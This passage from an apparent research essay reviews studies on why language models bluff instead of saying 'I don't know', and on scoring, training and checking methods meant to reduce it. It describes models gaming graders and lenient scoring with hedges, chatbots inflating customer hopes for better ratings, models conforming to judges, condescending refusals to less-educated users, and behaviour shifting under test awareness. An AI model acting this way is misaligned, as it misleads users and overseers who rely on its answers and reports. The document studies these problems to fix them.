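A model that looks ahead as the clerk does should bluff less after the warning, even if its training contained nothing similar, and even less when mistakes would do more harm. A model that only repeats what earned rewards should change little, unless the warning resembles messages for which raters rewarded cautious answers or which usually get cautious answers in ordinary text. The two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart in practice, because training with many kinds of reader may favour a model that works out what each reader wants, so either kind might answer more carefully after the warning. A model that understands the warning and ignores it gives better evidence, because a model that looks ahead should become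 more careful.

### Raising the cost of a mistake

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. If the penalty is λ, answering scores at least as well as abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong.

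When the penalty was 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on this exam averaged 67%. An answer with a 67% chance of being right has an expected score of about −2.6 at a penalty of 10, so abstaining would have been much better. Across the ten models, the choice to answer or abstain was consistent with the model's own stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Instructing the models to use that confidence made almost no difference.

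All ten models were badly overconfident on the exam, so some of the losses came from overestimating their own accuracy. But every model would have scored higher if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, even though those tests had no such penalty. Its caution seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the penalty for a mistake, which fits selection better than expectation.

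*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so there was no reason to answer. The models still refused only 6–42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers kept the same scoring but replaced the questions with a gamble on one of four options, the models refused 93–99% of the time. They evidently understood the scoring well enough to work out that refusing was best, but mostly didn't do so when they had a question to answer.

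Models scored better when Wu and colleagues asked them in separate steps for an answer, their confidence in it, and then a decision on whether to submit it. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. On the science questions, the average score was −3.66 when the models didn't know the scoring, −3.47 when they did, and −1.31 with the separate steps, which was still below the 0 they would have scored by refusing every question.

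Threats and bribes don't seem to help either. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested five models with eight prompts, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and the offer of a trillion-dollar tip. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on single questions moved by up to 36 percentage points, but each question had only 25 trials per prompt. If a model gets a question right half the time, chance alone would produce a swing of 28 points or more in about one comparison in 20. The study is weak evidence about bluffing, because it measured right answers on multiple-choice tests. A threat can't supply missing knowledge, and these prompts didn't invite the models to say "I don't know".

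### Telling a model to decline

Direct instructions have a much larger effect. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, gave three small open models instructions that ranged from encouraging an answer to demanding near certainty. They also divided wrong answers by confidence. They called an error a delusion if the model was more confident in it than it was, on average, in its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B declined trivia questions at these rates:

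| Instruction | All questions | Confident errors | Less confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to answer, even imperfectly | 3.3% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Say "I don't know" if you lack the information | 6.8% | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Say "I don't know" if you have any doubt | 26.1% | 23.5% | 51.6% |
| Refuse at the slightest doubt | 42.3% | 40.3% | 69.7% |

Simply permitting a model to decline had little effect, although similar permission removed most of the opinions on the invented law. The strictest instruction had a much larger effect, but the totals imply that it also made Llama decline about a third of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

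The model was most likely to decline questions on which it had been wrong and unsure, so the instruction made its answers depend more on its internal beliefs. It declined questions on which it had been confidently wrong only slightly more often than those it had answered correctly, as one would expect if the confident errors were sincere mistakes that it could not distinguish from knowledge.

The effect of the precise wording is less clear. The paper prints identical text for two of the six instructions, yet Llama declined 16.0% of the questions with one and 42.3% with the other, so one of them is presumably a misprint. Ranking the instructions by how often models declined also gives a different order for different models. Mistral-7B, for example, declined more often with one of the milder instructions than with the one labelled strictest.

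Models that ignore a 100-point penalty can still obey an order to refuse. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model can obey without considering consequences, whereas a penalty affects its answer only if it works out what the penalty implies. Some prompts combine a penalty with an instruction. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) includes one in which the user claims that mistakes will lead to prison and a fine, and also tells the model to choose "I don't know" when unsure. If such a prompt increases abstention, the instruction alone could explain the increase.

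Penalties can change a model's behaviour when they are part of its training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained without a penalty got a logic puzzle wrong 62.5% of the time. A model trained with a 1-point penalty got it wrong 4.7% of the time, and said "I don't know" when its reasoning reached a contradiction. This is a single puzzle, chosen as an illustration, but the contrast with the announced penalties is what we would expect if training selects for the behaviour it rewards.

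### Experts, novices and hostile judges

A model may infer who its reader is from the conversation. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each question. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all gave fewer correct answers about common misconceptions when the biography described a user who had little education or was not a native speaker of English. On school science questions, the drop was smaller and not always reliable.

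Part of Claude's drop came from refusing 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it told a user that the terminology was outside their "life experiences" in their "small village". The models may have taken less care with readers who seemed less able to spot a mistake, but that wouldn't explain the refusals. They may have been imitating the way some people talk down to others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that raters with less expertise may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes. These models are now old, and worse answers for some readers don't show that a model takes extra care for experts.

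*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with false statements in five languages. The researchers presented each statement in one of three ways:

- A user asked whether it was true.
- A student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources about it.
- A professor asked for academic papers about it.

Most of the seven models corrected the statement less often for the student and the professor than when a user asked them to check it. Across those two roles and all languages, 65.3% of replies contained some correction. When models corrected the user, they tended to be more direct with the student than with the professor. This looks like the opposite of the result in the Jim experiment.

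This comparison doesn't closely test the effect of a knowledgeable or critical reader, though, because the professor was making a claim rather than waiting to assess one. The professor's authority also gave the model a reason to think the claim was true, and the request changed from study resources to academic papers. A fairer comparison keeps the role and request the same and changes only the statement's source. In that comparison, models corrected a student less often when the statement came from a textbook than from a friend. They may have been deferring to the textbook, or sensibly judging it to be more reliable.

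The wording of the corrections also mattered. Of the replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed correction with praise or agreement, which usually came first. In *Pushback in a Haystack*'s follow-up study, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading replies. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after a direct correction and 28.7% of the time after an indirect one. Results were similar for German speakers but not for Chinese speakers, and each condition had only about 25 people per language. So a model can correct a false statement and still fail to convince many readers that it is inaccurate.

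Models can also conform to a judge who disagrees with them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' positions on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept only questions on which the models stayed consistent when the wording changed. They then described to each model a judge who would disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but seldom switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

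A hostile professor made Petrocelli's students more careful, but the models in these debates conformed, as Tetlock's participants did. The models had to persuade the judge, so taking the judge's side was a reasonable strategy. The judge did not actually hold the views described to the models, so they were responding only to the description. This is some evidence that a finished model can adapt to a reader it expects, although these models adapted by giving up their own positions.

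### Announcing a check

Nobody seems to have closely repeated Petrocelli's design on language models. Such an experiment would independently vary what the model knows, whether it may decline to answer, and whether it expects a knowledgeable judge. The closest studies test only parts of this design.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to report which factors mattered and how much, knowing how an auditor would choose what to check. When factors they rated as more important were more likely to be checked, the models more often gave relevant factors a score of zero. Five models responded strongly when the researchers spelled out the incentives, and more weakly when they had to learn from feedback over repeated rounds. Telling a trained model how it will be checked can therefore change its answers, but here it encouraged the models to report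 less.

Telling models who is responsible has had mixed effects. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), assigning individual rather than collective responsibility raised the models' scores by about 4 to 6 points in one domain and lowered them by nearly 5 in another. This analysis was exploratory, and for one model the effect depended partly on the wording.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how an earlier claim appeared in a conversation. When the evidence was neutral and a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. When the claim appeared instead in a confident earlier assistant turn, Gemma's abstention fell by 31.9 points, which resembles the way people defend a position they have already taken. But the insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, which might have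 prompted it to reply that it couldn't. Because the experiment changed both the speaker and the wording, it can't show which one caused the differences.

Repeated questions can also pressure models into giving an opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a neutral user asked 13 models for their opinions on disputed topics. When the questions were direct, the models took a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn. When the questions were indirect, they started at 8% and reached a similar rate only on the fifth turn. This doesn't show that the models were bluffing, because their opinions may have been well founded.

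### What a change in wording can show

A model can answer more carefully after a warning without caring more about evidence. Text written for engineers contains more qualifications than an advertisement, and a model can imitate them without checking the list again. To tell the difference, a researcher has to check whether unfounded claims become rarer while well-founded ones remain. The refusals that Xu and colleagues recorded partly meet this standard.

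Some prompts also make models more careful without changing the reader. *Pushback in a Haystack* tried starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute". This made models correct false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when a user asked them to check. It also made some models wrongly object to true statements. The phrase mentions no judge or penalty, so a similar improvement after "an expert will check this" might have little to do with the expert.

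A warning that answers will be checked may also signal to the model that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments that adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. The size and direction of the resulting change in behaviour depended on the model and the task. If the engineer's check makes the chatbot careful only because it sounds like a test, ordinary customers will not benefit.

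People and models differ in other ways that affect the comparison. Petrocelli's students had a reputation to protect and would have had to face the professor. A chatbot usually faces no such meeting, though its developer may train it differently after complaints. People may also avoid bluffing because they want to think of themselves as honest, but selection doesn't require a model to have that self-image. Models also don't get tired as students might, although the evidence that tiredness affects bullshitting is weak.

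Models are easier to test than people. Petrocelli had to rely on self-reports, but researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change one fact, and see whether the answer changes. They would learn much less by asking the model how careful it had been, since Wang and colleagues found that even a model's stated confidence hardly affected whether it chose to answer.

### Do the human findings add anything?

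In the Jim experiment, knowledgeable judges made a clear difference only to people who were free not to answer. By analogy, better checking of models' answers may achieve little if "I don't know" still earns no credit. This experiment is the best reply to a sceptic who says that models simply do what training rewards and that the human experiments add nothing to this.

But the same prediction follows from the rewards alone. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer. A bluff earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and 0 if the judge catches it. Let c be the share of bluffs that the judge catches, and a the credit for "I don't know". Then:

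average advantage of bluffing = 1 − c − a

Training increases bluffing whenever this is above zero. If "I don't know" earns nothing, even a judge who catches 99% of bluffs leaves a small advantage. Now suppose the model bluffs half the time before training and says "I don't know" otherwise. If the strength of the optimisation, β, is 5, the idealised RLHF formula gives these rates of bluffing afterwards:

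| | Judge catches 10% of bluffs | Judge catches 80% of bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" earns 0 | 99% | 73% |
| "I don't know" earns 0.5 | 88% | 18% |

As in the Jim experiment, only the combination of freedom to decline and a capable judge produces much restraint. The calculation doesn't include expectations, embarrassment or any other part of human psychology. The human experiments are therefore mainly a reason to test both changes together, and they don't reveal a separate mechanism in models.

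The comparison with people fails if a caught bluff loses 1 point instead of earning 0. In the same calculation, a judge who catches 80% of bluffs then reduces bluffing to about 5%, even when "I don't know" earns nothing, so good checking is enough by itself. The human pattern should carry over to training only when a caught bluff scores the same as, or only slightly less than, admitting ignorance. The usual benchmark rule gives 0 for both.

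## Would credit for "I don't know" remove the pressure to answer?

Training favours bluffing as long as a bluff that the judge catches scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore propose scoring wrong answers below abstentions and telling the model the penalty. They would add an instruction stating a confidence threshold, t, to ordinary benchmark questions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

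### When answering pays

If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it at a threshold of 50% but not at the higher ones:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
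|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Right-or-wrong grading is the same rule with the threshold t set to zero, so answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. With a higher threshold, a model can get the best score only if its decision to answer depends on what it believes. Some exams for people, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine, use similar penalties, and the American SAT used to.

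Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" earns t. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues show that subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this credit into a penalty for errors. Credit of 0.75 is therefore as strict as a penalty of 3 points. With credit of only 0.1, a model would still do better by guessing whenever it was more than 10% sure.

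The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. No single model will be best for both unless the question states the threshold. With that information, the same model can guess in a quiz and decline when a mistake would be dangerous.

A few new benchmarks score answers this way, but most of the best-known ones do not. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four long-established benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, that still give no credit for abstaining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which compares products that search documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%. The products are not told about the penalty, because the comparison is meant to measure how they behave as sold.

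Scoring with partial credit can also reward models for overstating their confidence. *VB* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, gives 0.25 points for abstaining, which discourages wild guesses. A right answer earns the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any confidence. A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.36 points if it states 60% confidence and 0.6 if it states 100%.

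### Is it enough to announce the rule?

Kalai and colleagues told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how much credit abstaining would earn on SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Having a program apply the threshold to a model's stated confidence is not enough either. When Wang and colleagues did this for their ten models, all ten still averaged below zero on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 points or more, because they were so overconfident. A model therefore needs to estimate its chances of being right accurately and consistently act on that estimate.

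The stated penalties did change which version of a model scored best. The consistency check that had lowered all four models' accuracy under ordinary grading now raised their scores at every penalty. Abstaining made no sense when there was no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues instead used the model's second answer to choose the better of the two, which also helped. A developer who compared versions by these scores would have a reason to keep the check.

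### Three rewards instead of two

The simplest way to build the rule into training is to fix the threshold at 50%. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Their algorithm has the model write several replies to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model doesn't know an answer, and half its replies are wrong while the other half are "I don't know". If both kinds get a reward of −1, neither is above the average and the model learns nothing. If there are three rewards, with "I don't know" scored between a wrong answer and a right one, "I don't know" is above the average and becomes more common. But when some of the replies are right, they raise the average, and "I don't know" can fall below it and become less common.

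Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on factual questions accompanied by web pages:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three rewards | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the third reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The method also worked on a larger Llama with 70 billion parameters. Averaged over four sets of questions, that model's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and it gave about as many right answers as before.

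Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. In theory, each one sets a different threshold:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which subtracts only 1 point for each error. If each error subtracts 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0 scores −1.6 per 100 questions and the one trained with 0.5 scores 3.1. The second model gives fewer wrong answers than the first, but the drop in right answers is larger, so it is the better choice only when an error matters more than a right answer.

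The grader matters as much as the rewards. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly. The rule probably marked too many right answers as wrong. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right but the grader accepts only 60% of right answers, the answer has a 48% chance of earning the point, so the model does better to abstain.

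### One model for every threshold

A user who needs a different level of caution would need a different model, unless training covers many thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* by putting a random threshold in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty. The model learned to abstain, but it did so about equally often at every threshold.

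He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in the algorithm. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards are spread out. Suppose one of four replies is wrong and the other three say "I don't know":

| Threshold | Rewards | Wrong reply, minus the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
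|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 90% | −9, 0, 0, 0 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but after the division it has the same effect whenever a group contains only two different rewards. Groups with all three rewards were rare, so announcing a stricter penalty taught the model almost nothing about being stricter.

He and colleagues removed the division, but then a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the training, because the penalty is 99 points at a threshold of 99% and grows without limit above that. They gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds, until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by the same positive number does not change whether answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

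A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters then did respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. On hard competition mathematics, raising the threshold from a low level removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

An accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% requested, and the model did much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, where it knew about 5% of the answers, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold, and it would have scored better by declining every question. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, the rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its chance of being right.

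### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can have the model state its confidence and let the user decide whether that is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, in a form that gives half the value of the one used in the forecasting tournament. A model that is 60% sure can expect the following:

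| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

In general, the expected reward is p² − (confidence − p)². It is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the expected reward. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

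This reward can be derived from the threshold rule. Suppose a model answers only at thresholds below its stated confidence, earning 1 − t when right and losing t when wrong. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived their own reward this way after training with random thresholds failed. A developer who cares most about high-stakes questions can give high thresholds more weight in the average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, with any such weighting, a model can't gain by misreporting its confidence.

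Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of them. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

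On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before this training, 46 with the right-or-wrong reward and 21 with the new reward. That is a large improvement, but a user who relied on the model's stated confidence on an unfamiliar subject would still often be misled. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a small model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, where it was right about 6% of the time. After training, the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one in 70% of comparisons, up from 56%. The researchers describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects. The ability to rank answers partly transferred, but the model's confidence was still about 46 points away from its accuracy.

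### Teaching a model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models on worked examples of self-checking instead of changing the reward. They built each example from a trivia question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A more capable model writes a related question that probes this answer, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something that follows from it.
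3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge model compares the two answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer, and if they don't, it ends with an abstention.

After training, the model writes out the whole check by itself before replying. Many of the training examples contain false answers. Altinisik and colleagues left these answers in the text for the model to read but did not train it to reproduce them, because it might then learn them as facts.

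They compared this with a common alternative, which trains a model to decline whatever it previously got wrong. An abstention counts as needless below if the original model had answered the question correctly. The results are for Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined needlessly | Declined properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to decline past errors | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
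| Trained to check itself | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The original model was right 77.0% of the time and wrong 22.0%, so self-checking removed more than half of its errors and few of its right answers. The tradeoff was worse for Llama 3.1, which lost 4.9 percentage points of right answers to remove 4.7 points of wrong ones.

The check should work best on bluffs, because a model with no settled answer, like the one that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, will tend to contradict itself. A model that has firmly learned a wrong answer will repeat it. Altinisik and colleagues also dropped examples in which the model was consistently wrong, so the training did not address such mistakes.

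### The cost of declining

All of these methods make a model withhold some right answers. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined questions where a model sometimes said "I don't know". When the model did answer, it was often wrong, but it got some of the questions right more than half the time and a few almost always. *CalibraRL* therefore adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question based on how well the model does on it.

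The worst case of needless abstention in the tests by Wei and colleagues was a model trained on examples that paired the questions it couldn't answer with "I don't know". It declined 91.3% of school mathematics problems, although the original model could solve 83.0% of the set. The model trained with three rewards declined only 2.7%. But counts of needless abstentions can exaggerate the loss, because some of the original model's right answers were lucky guesses. A clerk who stops guessing about 5G will also withhold some true answers, but customers lose little as a result.

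Users may still prefer a guess. If a developer adds a reward for approval to the threshold rule, and people's approval is worth g points more for an answer than for "I don't know", answering pays when:

p > t − g × (1 − t)

At a threshold of 75%, an advantage of 1 point for answering lowers the effective threshold to 50%, and an advantage of 3 points lowers it to zero. Approval training can therefore cancel the effect of credit for abstaining, even if the credit stays the same.

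A model can also admit ignorance and still offer a guess. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average only when the model has more than a 70% chance of being right. If the model says it doesn't know, it must also give its best guess and its confidence in that guess. In the shop example, the customer would learn both that the listing is blank and that similar phones usually have 5G.

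### Hedging as a new bluff

The threshold rule sorts replies into right, wrong and declined, a division that Kalai and colleagues themselves call "a false trichotomy". Suppose the chatbot is 60% sure and writes, "The cheapest phone may well support 5G." A lenient grader might count this as right if the phone has 5G and as an abstention if it doesn't. At a threshold of 75%, the hedge has an expected score of 0.6, compared with 0 for "I don't know" and −0.6 for a plain yes. Training with this grader would teach the model to hedge everything, including claims it is sure of.

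Such hedges are the weasel words that Liang and colleagues count as a form of bullshit. They sound careful but no longer depend on what the model believes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids the problem by accepting only a brief answer or the exact reply "IDK". Stated probabilities also prevent it, because a grader can score "60%" and a model loses points by saying 60% about everything. Kalai and colleagues warn that such probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" that someone's birthday is on a particular day.

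### Which bluffs can the credit reach?

The rule works only as well as the grader that applies it. Suppose a model is 20% sure of its answer, and its judge passes every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. The answer then has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%, chance of passing, so at a threshold of 75% bluffing still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". A higher threshold would prevent this bluff, but it would also stop the model from answering questions where it is 80% sure and the judge is strict.

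Long answers are harder to score than single facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography with any falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that the number of falsehoods should matter. Wu, Liu and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, although they had a reference answer only for the final result. When they multiplied these confidences to get the confidence in the whole solution, the model could claim 80% for each of ten steps and still end up with 11% overall. When they used the lowest confidence instead, the model could only get a low overall confidence by giving at least one step a low confidence, and this made it better at telling sound steps from faulty ones.

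That method still needs a final answer that someone can mark. The experiments with these rewards used mathematics, science and factual questions with known answers. For business advice or a 20-year forecast, nobody can tell during training whether an answer should lose a point. A developer can still reward "I don't know", but without a way to recognise good answers, the credit would encourage the model to say it even when it could give a useful answer.

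Where answers can be graded, the results resemble those of the surveys on the invented law, in which a "no opinion" option removed most but not all of the unfounded opinions. Wei and colleagues tested their models on questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained on a right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrongly, while the one trained with three rewards declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. Unlike the survey respondents, who only had to be shown the option, the models had to practise on thousands of graded questions before most of them used it.

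## Which kinds of checking would stop unfounded answers from passing?

Giving a model credit for saying "I don't know" works only if someone can tell an unfounded answer from a well-founded one. The simulated customer in the shop could not tell the difference, because it rated the chatbot before finding out what it had bought. Developers can try to fix this by delaying the rating, giving the judge more help, or rewarding the model for admitting afterwards that it guessed.

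### Rating the chatbot after the purchase

A customer who rates a chat as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and most of what they know about that comes from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by raising the customer's hopes.

Suppose a $200 phone has a blank 5G entry, a $250 phone has 5G, and 30% of phones like the cheaper one turn out to have it. On the purchase score that Liang and colleagues used, an unsuitable phone gets −1, buying nothing gets 0, and a suitable phone gets the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. The customer believes what the chatbot says and buys accordingly:

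| Chatbot's reply | Score the customer expects when the chat ends | Average score after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the $200 phone has 5G" | 1 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 |
| "The listing doesn't specify, but the $250 phone has 5G" | 0.94 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 |

A rating at the end of the chat slightly favours the bluff, while a rating after the purchase strongly favours the honest reply.

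In January 2025, Liang and colleagues tested this kind of hindsight feedback in training. A large Llama model played a customer who talked to two shops' chatbots and decided what to buy, if anything. In ordinary training, it then said which shop's service it preferred. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. These are the results for Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

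| Training | Satisfaction | Score for purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, rating at end of chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model, rating after outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| No reward model, rating at end of chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| No reward model, rating after outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell, until customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight, both rose.

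The simulated outcome did not have to be very accurate. The purchase score still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot model, rather than the large Llama, predicted the outcomes. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation does not include the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by making the customer more hopeful.

Some consequences take longer to appear than a missing feature does. Liang and colleagues also worked out how far a comparison between two chatbots can be wrong if the rater sees only the first N steps after the conversation:

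largest error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and 0.05 when N is 50. A rater who sees enough of what follows will therefore rank the chatbots almost correctly, if what they see is accurate.

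The customers and outcomes in training were all simulated, but Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, using Llama-3-8b. Each person had to buy a product with a certain feature, rated the chatbot, learned whether the product had the feature, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product:

| | Trained on ratings at end of chat | Trained on ratings after outcome |
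|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer comparing them by end-of-chat ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

The benefit also extended beyond shopping. The chatbot trained with hindsight did better than the ordinary one on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. When asked to spot hallucinations in answers, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training and 57% before either. Hindsight training did little to reduce sycophancy. A measure of how much the model's answers shifted with users' preferences was 66.7% after hindsight training, 70.0% after ordinary training and 68.5% before either.

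This is outcome accountability, which produced the best forecasts in Chang and colleagues' tournament. The buyer wants the facts to be right, and a persuasive explanation doesn't help once the wrong phone has arrived. But the buyer learns only about the product they bought. In one conversation that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot's list showed two that had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The purchase of that one received a score of 0.81, and the customer could not have known from the outcome that there was a cheaper one. A made-up claim also passes if it happens to be true, because a customer who was promised 5G and gets it has no reason to complain.

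When advice takes years to prove right or wrong, developers would have to check it against simulated outcomes. If the simulation contains the same errors as the model, advice based on those errors would pass.

### Letting two models argue

If nobody can wait for the outcome, the judge needs help while judging. One proposal is debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. A model that bluffs faces an opponent with a reason to expose the bluff, like the hostile professor in Petrocelli's experiment.

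Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. They used two-choice questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as American policy towards supersonic airliners in the 1970s. People chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

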